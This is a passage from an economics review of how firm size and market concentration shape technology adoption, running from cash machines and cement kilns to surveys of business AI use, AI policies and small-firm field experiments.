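Banks allow a cleaner comparison because the same technology reached many local markets that differed in concentration. *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984) found that, all else equal, larger banks and banks in more concentrated local markets were more likely to adopt cash machines in any given period. Rose and Joskow interpret the study as showing that banks used the machines partly to get around legal limits on opening branches.

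The finding on concentration is the opposite of the early result for scanners, and other research on banks is mixed. Spanish banks adopted cash machines fastest at an intermediate level of concentration. Among large US banks, concentration had little effect on the adoption of small business credit scoring, a statistical method of judging loan applications.

Sharma's *Behind the Diffusion Curve* suggests that the effect of concentration depends on timing. In this analysis of US cash machines, concentration raised a bank's chance of adopting only if a small proportion of the firms in its market already had them. A bank was also more likely to adopt as more of its competitors did. A study that covers mostly early years could therefore find a strong effect of concentration, while one of the same industry a few years later might find none.

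Market structure mattered most for scanners, too, while the technology was new, although concentration had the opposite effect. An early gap in AI agent adoption between concentrated and fragmented industries may therefore shrink as more firms adopt agents, whichever industries start out ahead.

### Machine tools and cement kilns

Karshenas and Stoneman studied how machine tools spread across British firms, but not how widely each firm used them. They found much stronger support for the effects of firm size and learning on the speed of adoption than for strategic effects such as racing a competitor. The speed also depended on the industry's growth, the cost of the tools and how firms expected that cost to change.

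Growth matters because a new kind of machine is easier to justify for a firm that needs another machine anyway than for one that would have to scrap a working machine. According to Karshenas and Stoneman, a firm with a working old machine should replace it only if the extra yearly profit covers the full yearly cost of the new one, while an expanding firm needs the extra profit to cover only the difference in cost between the new kind of machine and the old kind.

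Suppose a new tool costs $100,000 and earns $30,000 a year, while the old kind costs $60,000 and earns $24,000. At an interest rate of 10 percent, ignoring wear, the new tool costs $10,000 a year and the old kind $6,000. An expanding firm should buy the new tool, because it would earn $6,000 more a year for $4,000 in extra cost. A firm that already owns a working old tool should keep it, even if it is just as large and well informed, because replacing it would add the same $6,000 in earnings at a cost of $10,000.

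Cement kilns are a much more expensive technology. *Finding Mr. Schumpeter* (Macher, Miller and Osborne, 2021) examined every US decision between 1973 and 2013 to adopt the precalciner kiln, which heats the raw materials before they enter the main furnace. Plants were more likely to adopt it if fuel was expensive, local demand was strong and they had few competitors nearby.

According to a working-paper version (Macher, Miller and Osborne, 2017), the new kilns use 25 to 35 percent less energy, but a plant needs a complete refit to install one, and a modern cement plant costs roughly $800 million. Cement is expensive to transport, so the number of competing plants within trucking distance is a reasonable measure of competition. Plants had about 21 such competitors on average.

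Comparing plants that have many competitors with plants that have few could hide the effect of competition, because a booming area attracts competitors and also makes a new kiln more worthwhile. To reduce this bias, Macher and colleagues used the number of competitors 20 years earlier to predict the current number. They estimated that 10 percent more competitors lowered the chance of adoption by about 14 to 24 percent. In an average year, plants replaced 1.8 percent of their older kilns with new ones, so 10 percent more competitors would lower that rate to about 1.4 to 1.5 percent.

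They attribute this to competition, which leaves each plant with too little output to recover the cost of the kiln. If a kiln saves $5 per ton and costs the equivalent of $4 million a year, a plant needs to sell 800,000 tons a year to break even. A plant that could sell that much with its local market to itself might fall short if it had to compete with several others.

An industry can also modernize when old plants close. Of the 460 older kilns in the data, owners replaced 144 with precalciner kilns and closed 244 without replacing them. Closures were more common where there were more competitors, although the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on adoption. By 2013, precalciner kilns made up 74 percent of the industry's capacity, while the number of plants had fallen from 159 to 95. In a fragmented industry, a rising share of output from firms with AI agents might likewise mean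 that firms without them are closing.

### Drug-coated stents

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The first stent coated with a drug to stop the artery from narrowing again reached US hospitals in April 2003. A study by Karaca-Mandic, Town and Wilcock (2016), summarized on the blog Healthcare Economist, used 2003 and 2004 claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. It found that the coated stents spread faster in markets where cardiology practices faced more competition, while competition among hospitals made no clear difference.

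The study measured competition with the HHI and with a model of where patients would go based on how far they lived from each practice. The model helps because a good practice may attract many patients and also adopt new treatments early, which could make concentration look like the cause of adoption. Karaca-Mandic and co-authors suggest that hospitals faced conflicting pressures, because they needed the new stents to keep patients but also had to pay for them.

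*The Diffusion of New Medical Technology* (Chandra, Malenka and Skinner, 2013) also found no support for the idea that competition between hospitals speeds adoption. In the year after coated stents were launched, they made up 83 percent of all stents in the fastest fifth of hospitals and 33 percent in the slowest fifth. Hospitals that already had better results adopted sooner. Serious problems within a year of the procedure affected 5.0 percent of patients in the fastest group and 6.4 percent in the slowest, but a similar gap had existed before the new stents arrived. If well-run businesses are the first to adopt AI agents, comparing adopters with other businesses could mislead in the same way.

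Other medical evidence is less consistent. *Hospital market concentration and the use of mechanical circulatory support devices* cites studies in which several surgical methods, including robot-assisted surgery, were more common in unconcentrated hospital markets. *Diffusing Innovations Under Market Competition* (Jin, Lien and Tao, 2025) used data on coated stents in the Taipei area and found that more competition among hospitals lowers prices but weakens their incentive to adopt.

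How the providers compete may explain part of the conflict. A US cardiologist can't win Medicare patients by undercutting Medicare's rates, but can attract them with a newer treatment. When hospitals compete on price, as in the Taipei study, competition can reduce what they earn from a new treatment. Carriers that find loads through brokers compete heavily on price, so they may be more like the Taipei hospitals than US cardiology practices.

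The stents also show that a product can spread faster than evidence about its safety. According to Chandra and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first coated stent after experience with 673 patients, and the manufacturer shipped more than 260,000 in the first five months. By the end of October 2003, the FDA had received more than 290 reports of blood clots and 60 reports of deaths associated with the device. Researchers later found a small added risk of clots, which drugs could reduce. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, there is about an even chance that none of 673 patients will have it. Competition that speeds adoption can therefore expose more people to a rare fault before anyone detects it.

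### Opportunities to adopt

Rose and Joskow point out that large firms have more occasions to adopt a new technology, an objection that applies to many of the findings on firm size. They give the example of two electric utilities, with 1,000 and 100 megawatts of capacity, that both grow by 10 percent a year. If generating units come in blocks of 100 megawatts, the large utility builds one next year, while the small one may not build for ten years. The large utility gets the new technology first even if both would choose it at the first opportunity.

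Now suppose ten of these small utilities build in different years, so that together they add about one unit a year, the same as the large utility. The new technology supplies the same share of power in both cases, but in a count of firms, the large utility appears to adopt immediately and the small ones appear slow to adopt. Rose and Joskow cite a test proposed by the economist Edwin Mansfield, under which a large firm is more progressive only if it responds faster than an equivalent group of small firms would.

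Rose and Joskow studied 144 US utilities that built steam generating units between 1950 and 1980. They looked at two designs that saved fuel by using steam at higher pressure. To separate a utility's willingness to adopt a new design from its opportunity to do so, they counted the times it built a unit with an older design as well as the times it chose the new one. Nearly all the utilities were local monopolies, so differences in competition could not account for the results.

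For one of the designs, a standard analysis that ignored opportunities would have doubled the apparent effect of size and made the effects of ownership and potential cost savings look much smaller than they were. After the correction, larger utilities still adopted sooner than smaller ones, and investor-owned utilities sooner than public and cooperative ones.

The steel industry is an exception to the usual pattern. As Rose and Joskow report, Sharon Oster compared individual plants instead of firms, which largely avoids the problem. Plants owned by large steel companies took longer to adopt two new processes, but the difference was statistically significant only for the basic oxygen furnace.

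Surveys of AI use can have a similar bias. Suppose every employee has a 1 percent chance of using an agent, regardless of the employer. A firm with five employees has about a 5 percent chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 100 employees has a 63 percent chance. A survey measuring the share of firms with at least one user would show a large gap between small and large firms, even though their employees are equally likely to use an agent.

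### Effects of adoption on concentration

Adoption can also change how concentrated a market is. Hannan and McDowell (1990), in *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure*, examined local banking markets after banks had installed cash machines. Concentration rose when large banks adopted the machines and tended to fall when small banks did, because adopters had some success in attracting customers from competitors.

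Suppose one bank has 40 percent of a market and three others have 20 percent each, for an HHI of 2,800. If the largest bank installs cash machines and takes one percentage point from each competitor, the HHI rises to 2,932. If a small bank installs them instead and takes three points from the largest, the HHI falls to 2,698.

Miller, Osborne and colleagues (2023) found in *Technology and Market Power* that concentration and markups, the gap between prices and costs, increased in the cement industry between 1974 and 2019 while prices did not rise. They attribute this to the precalciner kiln, which lowered costs. When costs fall, producers can earn more per ton without raising prices.

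Market concentration and technology adoption influence each other, so data from a single point in time can mislead. If AI agents turn out to be common in concentrated industries, concentration may have encouraged adoption, or large early adopters may have taken business from competitors and made those industries more concentrated. Telling these explanations apart requires data on market shares from before the agents arrived.

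### From equipment to subscriptions

The studies agree much more about size than about concentration:

| Technology | Larger firms | More concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery scanners | Unclear | Slower at first, little difference later |
| Cash machines, US | Faster | Faster, mainly while few competitors had them |
| Machine tools, UK | Faster | Little sign of strategic effects |
| Cement kilns | Not tested directly | Faster with fewer nearby competitors |
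| Coated stents, US cardiology practices | Not tested here | Slower |
| Power plants | Faster | Not tested |
| Steel furnaces | Slower | Not tested |

None of these results supports a general rule that fragmented industries adopt slowly. Firm size is a better guide to adoption speed, since larger firms adopted sooner in several industries and the pattern held after Rose and Joskow's correction. But firm size is not the same as market concentration, and larger firms' advantage may depend on the technology's price and how firms can buy it.

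Cement is a particularly poor guide to software, because Macher and colleagues expect their result to apply to technologies whose cost doesn't depend on how much a firm produces. A cement plant can't install part of a kiln, but a carrier may be able to subscribe to a dispatch agent for one truck. Competition matters less when even a small firm can pay in proportion to its use, though subscribers still bear the costs of setup and checking. Driverless trucks fall in between, because a carrier can buy them one at a time but may need expensive support for the first.

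Online banking is a closer comparison. *Strategic Online-Banking Adoption* (Hernández-Murillo, Llobet and Fuentes, 2006) cites an estimate that in 2000 it cost a bank more than $500,000 to build its own system. Outsourcing cost much less, so a small bank could offer the service without building a system. About 1,100 US banks and thrifts had websites for transactions in 1999, and about 6,600 banks, or 80 percent of the total, had them by the end of 2006.

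Even so, size was the main influence on which banks adopted transaction websites between 2003 and 2006. Banks without one at the start of that period had, on average, 80 percent fewer branches than banks with one. Banks also adopted sooner if competitors in their markets had done so. Hernández-Murillo and colleagues suggest that setup costs vary little with a bank's size, and that community banks, which rely on personal contact to screen customers, may gain less from reaching a wider market. Outsourcing lowered the cost for small banks but didn't change how much they would gain from adopting.

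Software is also easier to give up than a kiln. The cement study reasonably treats adoption as irreversible, but a carrier can subscribe to an agent in March and cancel in May because it misreads contracts. A hazard model of first adoption would still count that carrier as an adopter, so measuring the spread of agents also requires data on how many firms keep using them.

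## Surveys of AI use and safeguards by firm size

Statistical agencies and central banks now regularly ask businesses whether they use AI. They usually break down the answers by number of employees and by sector, but seldom by how concentrated the sector is. The surveys therefore show directly how AI use varies with firm size. They are relevant to fragmentation mainly because fragmented industries have a larger share of their workers in small firms.

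### The US Census survey

The Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, the bureau samples 1.2 million businesses each year and surveys them in groups of 200,000, contacting each firm every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms, or roughly one in ten, answered each round.

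Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and bookkeeping. Based on Allen's figures, the rate of AI use rose from about 5 percent under the old question to 12 percent under the new one in manufacturing, and from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services. A comparison of early 2025 with 2026 therefore mixes real growth with the effect of the broader definition.

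The new wording also widened the gap in reported AI use between small and large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees were about as likely to report using AI as firms with 50 to 249 under the old question, but reported use rises more clearly with size under the new one. A likely reason is that larger firms have more separate functions, and using AI in any one of them counts as a yes.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. By the end of that period, the rate was 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees, 32 percent for those with 100 to 249, and under 20 percent for those with four or fewer. Use rose over these months among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Most responding firms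 are small, so a shortage of responses probably doesn't explain the lack of a significant change among them, but five months is a short time to detect a trend.

Between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Such expectations have been fairly accurate before. Allen reports that at the start of 2025 about 9 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and about the same share were using it at the end of June.

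The bureau added a longer set of AI questions in the winter of 2025–26. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used the answers to separate AI use by the firm from AI use by its workers. They found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. By these figures, the average firm that uses AI has about twice as many employees as the average firm that doesn't. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

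Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and information technology. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and 2 percent of firms reported that it had reduced employment.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys taken within weeks of each other in late 2025 give very different pictures of AI use in the United States:

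| Source of the answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census) | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Businesses (Census) | Workers at those firms | 32% |
| Individuals (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | Workers at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts and which firms it reaches. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms but employ 27 percent of workers, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. Results therefore mostly describe small businesses when a survey counts firms, and large ones when it counts workers.

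Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' figure. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers this way, the rate of AI use rose from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Other factors must account for most of the remaining 46.

Allen offers several possible explanations for the gap. Firms that answer the Census may still think the question refers to substantial use, because of its earlier wording. Some respondents don't know what their colleagues do, but only 10 or 11 percent said they didn't know, too few to close the gap even if all their firms used AI. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their companies are keeping up.

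Another comparison suggests that firms overlook some of their employees' AI use. In the Census supplement, firms that reported that their workers use AI for their tasks employ 41 percent of workers. In the survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers said they use generative AI. Both figures could be right only if practically every worker at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but it seems more likely that many firms answered no while some of their employees were using chatbots.

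Bonney and colleagues found signs of this in the Census data too. Workers used AI in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function, so in at least 5 percent of firms employees used AI for tasks although the firm had not adopted it. Those firms are unlikely to have decided how employees should check the results.

Respondents who say they use AI may also use it very little. In the survey of individuals, only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. None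 of these adoption rates would distinguish a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot from one that has an agent book every load.

### The gap between small and large firms

British surveys find a similar gap, though at quite different levels of use. The Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 28 percent of businesses with up to nine employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 49 percent of those with 250 or more. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, based on interviews with 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026, puts the rates at 40 percent for sole traders and 82 percent for large businesses, counting only those that handle digital data. *AI Adoption Research*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned in early 2025, covered firms with at least five employees and found rates of 14 percent for those with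 five to nine employees and 36 percent for large ones.

The share of the smallest firms that use AI ranges from 14 to 40 percent, depending on the survey. The ratio between large and small firms varies less, with large firms 1.8 to 2.6 times as likely to use AI. A single survey is therefore a poor guide to how many small firms use AI, though it shows more reliably how they compare with large ones.

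The share of businesses using AI doubled from 16 to 32 percent between the two waves of the DSIT survey, and reached 45 percent in real estate, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The second wave, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), drew on 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026.

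Whether small firms are falling further behind in AI use depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or in years. Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes a "two-speed race" in which use among large British firms rose from under 20 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2025, while use among firms with fewer than 50 employees reached only 26 percent. That is a gap of 18 percentage points. But large firms must have passed 26 percent between 2023 and 2025, so small firms were less than two years behind. Even if that delay stays the same, the percentage-point gap widens at first and closes later as adoption spreads.

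Allen points out that the smallest US firms use more AI than their size would predict. In the executive survey, use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was about the same in every size class except the largest. To see what size alone would predict, suppose that 19 percent of three-person firms have at least one AI user. If workers choose independently, each has about a 7 percent chance of being a user, since 1 − 0.93³ is roughly 0.19. A firm with 250 such workers would almost certainly have a user, yet only 37 percent of firms that size told the Census they used AI.

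Large firms probably apply a stricter standard when they answer, and workers in the same office do not choose independently. Even so, the calculation supports Rose and Joskow's objection that large firms have more opportunities to adopt, so a rate twice as high doesn't show that their workers are keener on AI.

Firm age is part of the explanation. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms, which are usually small. Another part is probably that chatbots are easy enough for a one-person business to adopt.

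Among firms that have adopted AI, small firms have a larger share of their staff using it than bigger firms do. In DSIT's 2025 survey, that share averaged 38 percent in firms with five to nine employees, 26 percent in those with 10 to 49, 18 percent in medium-sized firms and 20 percent in large ones. The pattern resembles the slower spread of scanners within leading grocery chains.

Multiplying the share of firms that use AI by the share of staff who use it at those firms roughly gives the share of all staff who use AI. For the smallest firms in the survey, 14 percent times 38 percent is about 5 percent of staff. For large firms, 36 percent times 20 percent is about 7 percent. The gap between the two groups is about two points for staff, compared with 22 points for firms. The result is approximate because the staff shares are averages across firms and come from one person's estimate of what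 colleagues do.

### From firm size to industry structure

Differences in firm size can make one industry look slower to adopt AI than another, even if firms of the same size behave identically in both. Suppose that 19 percent of small firms and 37 percent of large firms use AI in every industry, roughly as in the Census results. If s is the share of an industry's workers in small firms, its employment-weighted rate is 37 − 18s percent. The rate is then 20.8 percent in an industry with 90 percent of its workers in small firms, and 35.2 percent in one with 10 percent. Firm size alone therefore produces a gap of about 14 points, even if competition has no effect.

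Fragmentation is easy to confuse with small firm size, so a researcher has to remove the effect of firm size before testing whether fragmentation itself slows adoption. An industry of ten firms with 1,000 workers each is far more concentrated than an industry of 1,000 such firms, but in this example both have an adoption rate of 37 percent because all their firms are large.

The effect nearly disappears when a survey counts firms instead of workers. If 99 percent of the firms in one industry and 90 percent in another are small, the same rates mean that 19.2 and 20.8 percent of firms use AI. Size can therefore explain very little of the difference the Census Bureau found in May 2026, when 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail. The kind of work probably explains more, because the sectors with high rates work largely with text and data.

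British survey results fit this explanation. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 90 percent of transport and storage firms neither used AI nor planned to, compared with 80 percent of all firms. Transport and storage firms were also more likely to regard AI as irrelevant to their business. The sector includes warehouses and large logistics companies as well as small hauliers, so it's unclear from these results how much of the reluctance comes from fragmentation.

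General business surveys are of little use for studying farming. The Census survey leaves out farms, and the UK government omitted agriculture from its 2026 results because too few farms took part. Surveys of farmers are therefore needed. Medical practices similarly require surveys of physicians, because business surveys combine small offices with hospitals under "health care."

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to measuring the effect of competition. They studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025, using a Eurostat survey of firms with at least ten workers. Their model relates the share of firms using AI in each industry to the obstacles firms reported, the industry's skills and organization, public policy and the age of the workforce, controlling for average firm size.

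The analysis of national rules compared industries that the rules affect to different degrees. Suppose one country restricts competition among energy and telecommunications companies and another doesn't. If AI use is 6 points lower in the first country in an industry that buys a lot from those suppliers, but only 2 points lower in an industry that buys little, the extra 4 points are the estimated effect of the restriction. A general difference between the countries, such as income, would affect both industries, so subtracting one gap from the other removes it.

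Cette and colleagues found lower AI adoption where rules curbed competition in industries that supply important inputs. They suggest that such rules make energy, communications and business services more expensive or worse, which raises the cost of using AI. They also suggest that the rules weaken the pressure to adopt it. They measured the rules before the period they studied, so AI adoption can't have caused them, but other policies that often accompany such rules might contribute to the result.

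The finding concerns competition among suppliers, not the structure of the industry that adopts AI. A rule that restricts competition also doesn't measure how concentrated the suppliers are. The model includes a separate constant for each industry, which absorbs any lasting difference between industries that all the countries share. If road haulage were slow to adopt AI everywhere because it is fragmented everywhere, the model would treat that slowness as a fixed feature of haulage.

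The strongest obstacles in the study were practical, such as too little expertise or data, and software that didn't fit existing processes. These obstacles became more strongly linked to low adoption over time, while legal, ethical and cost concerns became less so. This suggests that setup work remains a barrier even as firms become more comfortable with AI and its price, though firms that use more AI may also notice more of these problems. The survey covered only firms with at least ten workers, so it left out most trucking companies.

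### What the surveys show about agents

Few of these surveys ask about agents separately. DSIT did in early 2025, and 7 percent of the firms that used AI said they used "agentic AI". Since 16 percent of firms used AI, this is about 1 percent of all firms. Only 59 firms in the survey used agentic AI, too few for a reliable breakdown by size. Nearly two-thirds of them had bought a ready-made product, and 12 percent had developed one in-house.

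The technology has changed a lot since this figure was collected, and the figure was uncertain even then. In DSIT's follow-up interviews, very few people could explain what agentic AI was, including people whose firms already used AI. Firms might therefore have overlooked an agent inside their accounting package or counted an ordinary chatbot as an agent.

Better evidence on the heavier grades of use comes from the UK government's data survey, which asked firms using AI whether they had integrated it with their existing business systems. An agent that books loads or sends invoices needs such a connection, although many connected tools, such as a writing assistant in a word processor, are not agents. The survey also asked about written AI policies:

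| Business size | Use AI | AI users with integrated tools | AI users with a formal written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole traders | 40% | 18% | 3% |
| Up to 9 employees | 41% | 27% | 8% |
| 10 to 49 | 51% | 31% | 17% |
| 50 to 249 | 58% | 31% | 22% |
| 250 or more | 82% | 57% | 56% |

Large businesses are about twice as likely as sole traders to use AI, but more than six times as likely to use integrated tools. Multiplying the first two columns gives about 47 percent of large businesses and 7 percent of sole traders using integrated tools. The adoption threshold would predict this wider gap, because integration has setup costs that a chatbot avoids. Some sole traders may also have no business system to connect.

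Few AI-using firms of any size had tools that made decisions without human involvement. The share was 8 percent among large businesses and 5 percent among sole traders. Because the rate was low even among large firms, the low rate among small firms is weak evidence that fragmentation slows the adoption of agents.

### Policies, training and human checking

In the same survey, 3 percent of sole traders who used AI had a formal written policy, compared with 56 percent of large businesses that used it. This share rose much more steeply with firm size than AI use itself did. Another 12 percent of AI users had an informal policy or guidance, and that share did not vary with firm size.

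The lack of a formal AI policy matters more in larger firms. A sole trader has no employees to instruct and may follow sensible habits without writing them down. In a firm with 30 employees, several people may be using AI in ways the owner never sees. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees that used AI, 83 percent had no formal policy. The share was 44 percent among large firms that used AI, which is harder to excuse because they have the most staff to guide and the most resources to write a policy.

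In an industry where 90 percent of the workers at AI-using firms are in firms with 10 to 49 employees and the rest are in large firms, about 21 percent of those workers would, by the same calculation, be at a firm with a formal policy. If the proportions were reversed, 52 percent would be. This gap of 31 points compares with 14 for AI use in the earlier example, so a fragmented industry could come fairly close to a concentrated one in adoption and still have far fewer workers covered by written rules.

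Whether a firm has a formal AI policy depends on more than its size. In finance and insurance, 20 percent of firms using AI had one, compared with 3 percent in real estate and 2 percent in wholesale and retail. The UK government suggests that the complexity of regulation may explain these differences between sectors. Among firms that understood the official guidance on AI, 30 percent had a formal policy, compared with 1 percent of firms that had never heard of it. Large firms were more likely to understand the guidance, so size probably explains part of this difference.

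Only 17 percent of sole traders who knew of the guidance found it clear and easy to understand, compared with 38 percent of large businesses. A large firm can ask its lawyers what an unclear rule means, while a sole trader has to work it out alone or pay someone. Clearer guidance might therefore help small firms more than large ones, although the survey can't show whether it would lead them to write policies.

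A written policy is also weak evidence of what people do. Among firms with any AI policy, formal or informal, 62 percent included guidance on which of the firm's data and files AI tools may access. The proportion was about the same for firms of every size.

There is less evidence on training. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 42 percent of firms using or planning to use AI said they would invest in retraining or developing their workforce over the next year. These firms were reporting plans, and the training could be anything from a short video to a course on checking an agent's work.

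Small and large firms also assess AI differently before they adopt it. DSIT's interviewers found that micro and small businesses often used trial and error, and one tiny information company called its approach "completely ad-hoc". Mid-sized and large businesses more often required a formal analysis of the return on investment. But firms use that analysis to estimate whether a tool will save money, and they can do it thoroughly without testing for dangerous mistakes.

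Human checking of AI output does not rise steadily with firm size. DSIT found that 87 percent of both micro and large businesses applied at least some human input or checking, compared with 77 percent of mid-sized businesses. Across all sizes, 67 percent reported significant checking and 2 percent reported none. Micro businesses may match large ones because the person who asks for a text is often the person who uses it, and reads it before doing so.

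These answers came from the person responsible for technology at each firm, who had reason to describe the firm's practices favorably and could not see every use of AI. In the follow-up interviews, most firms said someone always reviewed AI output, but they usually left the review to whoever had used the tool. Only a few had a specific procedure, such as a checklist. A small construction firm said it didn't monitor its AI, and a large firm in the farming, mining, manufacturing and energy group said its use of ChatGPT needed no oversight.

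Most of this checking involved text, since 85 percent of the firms using AI used it to process or generate language. Reading a draft before sending it takes a minute and no special training. Checking an agent that has already accepted a load means comparing the booking with the contract, the driver's hours and the truck's location. DSIT did not ask about these two kinds of checking separately.

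## Field experiments with small businesses and clinics

Field experiments can isolate one cause at a time. Researchers give a tool, money or help to randomly chosen firms and compare them with firms that received something else or nothing. Surveys can't show whether small firms use less AI because of their size or because of something that often goes with it, such as less experienced managers. Most experiments with small firms took place in developing countries, and some involved no AI, but they tested obstacles that are likely to affect AI agents too.

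### Obstacles inside the firm

A firm above the adoption threshold may still not adopt. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2014) studied soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a cluster of 135 firms with a median of 16 employees. Workers cut hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather with a hand-held metal die. The researchers designed a die that fits the pentagons closer together, so a sheet yields about 272 of them instead of 250. This lowers total costs by about 1 percent, in an industry where profit margins average 8 percent.

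In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, gave $300 in cash to 18 others and gave nothing to 79. With a free die, the median firm could recover the remaining costs of switching in 19 days. Yet 15 months later, only five of the 35 firms had used the die to make more than 1,000 balls.

The reason firms gave most often was that their cutters were unwilling to use the new die. More than 90 percent of firms paid purely by the piece, and the die slows cutters down, at least at first. If pentagons take a third of a cutter's time and the die makes them take 50 percent longer, the cutter earns about 14 percent less per hour. An owner could easily make up the lost pay, because cutting labor is less than 1 percent of the cost of a ball. But the owner first had to know that the die was worth using, and the lower pay gave workers a reason to say it wasn't.

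In September 2013, the researchers tested this explanation on the 31 original firms still in business. At 15 firms, they explained the problem to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's wages if they showed the owner they could use the die. The other 16 firms got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Five of the 13 in the bonus group adopted it, and none in the other group did.

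If the same five firms would have adopted anyway, the chance of all five being assigned to the bonus group would be about 2 percent. The bonus offer therefore probably increased adoption, but the sample is too small to estimate by how much, and the explanation to the owner may have contributed.

An owner-driver has no conflict of interest over adopting an agent, because the same person does the work and keeps the savings. At a carrier with 20 trucks, a dispatcher who earns a commission on each load could lose money while learning to check an agent's bookings, and might tell the owner that the agent doesn't work. Large firms can have the same problem, so it is a poor explanation for differences between fragmented and concentrated industries. But it suggests that cheaper subscriptions alone won't bring agents into every firm that would benefit.

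### Buying skills from outside

Small firms also lack specialists. Anderson and McKenzie (2022), in *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, compared ways of making up for this in Nigeria. Their sample was 753 firms with 2 to 15 workers and average profits of about $1,000 a month. They assigned the firms at random to a control group or to one of four kinds of help:

| Help | What the firm received | Cost per firm |
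|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours online and 12 days in person for the owner | $2,000 |
| Consulting | 88 hours of personal advice | $4,000 |
| Insourcing | A subsidized full-time accounting or marketing worker | About $2,000 |
| Outsourcing | A subsidized outside specialist, typically one day a week | About $2,000 |

After two years, training had no significant effect on how the firms handled finance and marketing, while insourcing, outsourcing and consulting improved their practices. McKenzie reports in the World Bank's *Teach a man to fish and maybe he'll catch something* that outsourcing and consulting also raised sales, profits and employment. Firms in the outsourcing group earned $98 a month more in the second year, enough to cover the program's full cost in under two years. The result for insourcing was too imprecise to show whether it raised profits.

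A firm with six workers can't keep a marketing specialist busy all week, but it can hire one for a day. Outside suppliers can therefore give small firms some of the advantages of scale, as outsourcing did for small banks that wanted to offer online services.

McKenzie, however, considers the approach tested in Nigeria unsuitable for most firms with one or two people, because they can't afford the extra expense. Firms may also need more than a list of suppliers. ANDE, a network of organizations that support small businesses in developing countries, summarizes a related study in which better information alone did not increase firms' use of professional services.

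### AI advice and the owner's judgment

AI could provide some of this expertise at a much lower price. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an AI business adviser with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops. The treatment group could ask the adviser unlimited questions over WhatsApp, and the control group received a standard business guide. The adviser used GPT-4 and gave three to five practical suggestions in each answer.

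On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses were doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker performers more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise. Stronger performers found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. If an agent could change prices by itself, the owner's judgment would matter even more, because a bad suggestion could take effect before the owner had considered it.

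If this pattern held in a fragmented industry, AI could widen the gaps between small firms without raising their average performance. Suppose one business earns $300 a month and another earns $50. A 15 percent gain for the first and a 10 percent loss for the second would raise the ratio of their earnings from 6 to about 7.7. Several years of such changes could push weaker firms out of the industry, although the trial followed businesses for only two months after they received the adviser.

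Another obstacle is not knowing where to use AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran an experiment with 515 high-growth startups. All the firms received AI tools, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). The treatment group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general business practices.

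The case studies led firms to find 44 percent more uses for AI and made them 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Revenue was 1.9 times as high as in the control group, but the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. An average can rise this much even if most firms gain nothing. For example, if ten firms earn $1,000 each and one of them grows to $10,000, the average rises to $1,900.

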